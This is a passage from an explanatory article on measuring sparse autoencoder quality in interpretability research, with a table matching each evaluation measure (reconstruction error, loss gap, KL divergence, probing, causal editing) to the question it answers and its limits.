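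Reconstruction measures are therefore the most repeatable, so they are convenient for comparing small design changes. But an SAE can improve on a repeatable measure without recovering features any better, as the artificial data showed. *SynthSAEBench* also includes a case where reconstruction and feature recovery conflict. Shi and colleagues describe encoders that reconstruct well by exploiting the overlap between true directions without recovering those directions.

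### Matching the measure to the question

The choice of measure should follow from the claim a researcher wants to make.

| Measure | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error or FVU | How close are the reconstructions to the activations? | Whether the error affects predictions, especially if one direction holds most of the variance |
| Loss gap | How much worse does the spliced model predict real text? | Changes among tokens other than the correct one |
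| Loss recovered | How does the loss gap compare with the damage from ablation? | Whether the gap is large, since ablation does extreme damage |
| KL divergence | How far do the spliced model's predictions move from the original's? | Whether the model reaches them in the same way |
| Accuracy on one task after a splice | Does a particular ability survive? | Every other ability |
| Certificate | Does the splice preserve enough information to bound the original model's loss, allowing for sampling error? | Whether the damage is small |
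| Comparison with frozen baselines | Could an SAE with random or nearly random parts score as well? | Which of the learned directions the model uses |
| Recovery of known features in artificial data | Can this type of SAE find the true directions when they exist? | Whether real activations have the same structure |
| Sparse probing | Can a classifier detect a concept from a few latents? | Whether the model uses those latents |
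| Causal editing (RAVEL) | Can changing latents alter one fact and leave related facts alone? | Whether those latents match the model's own features |
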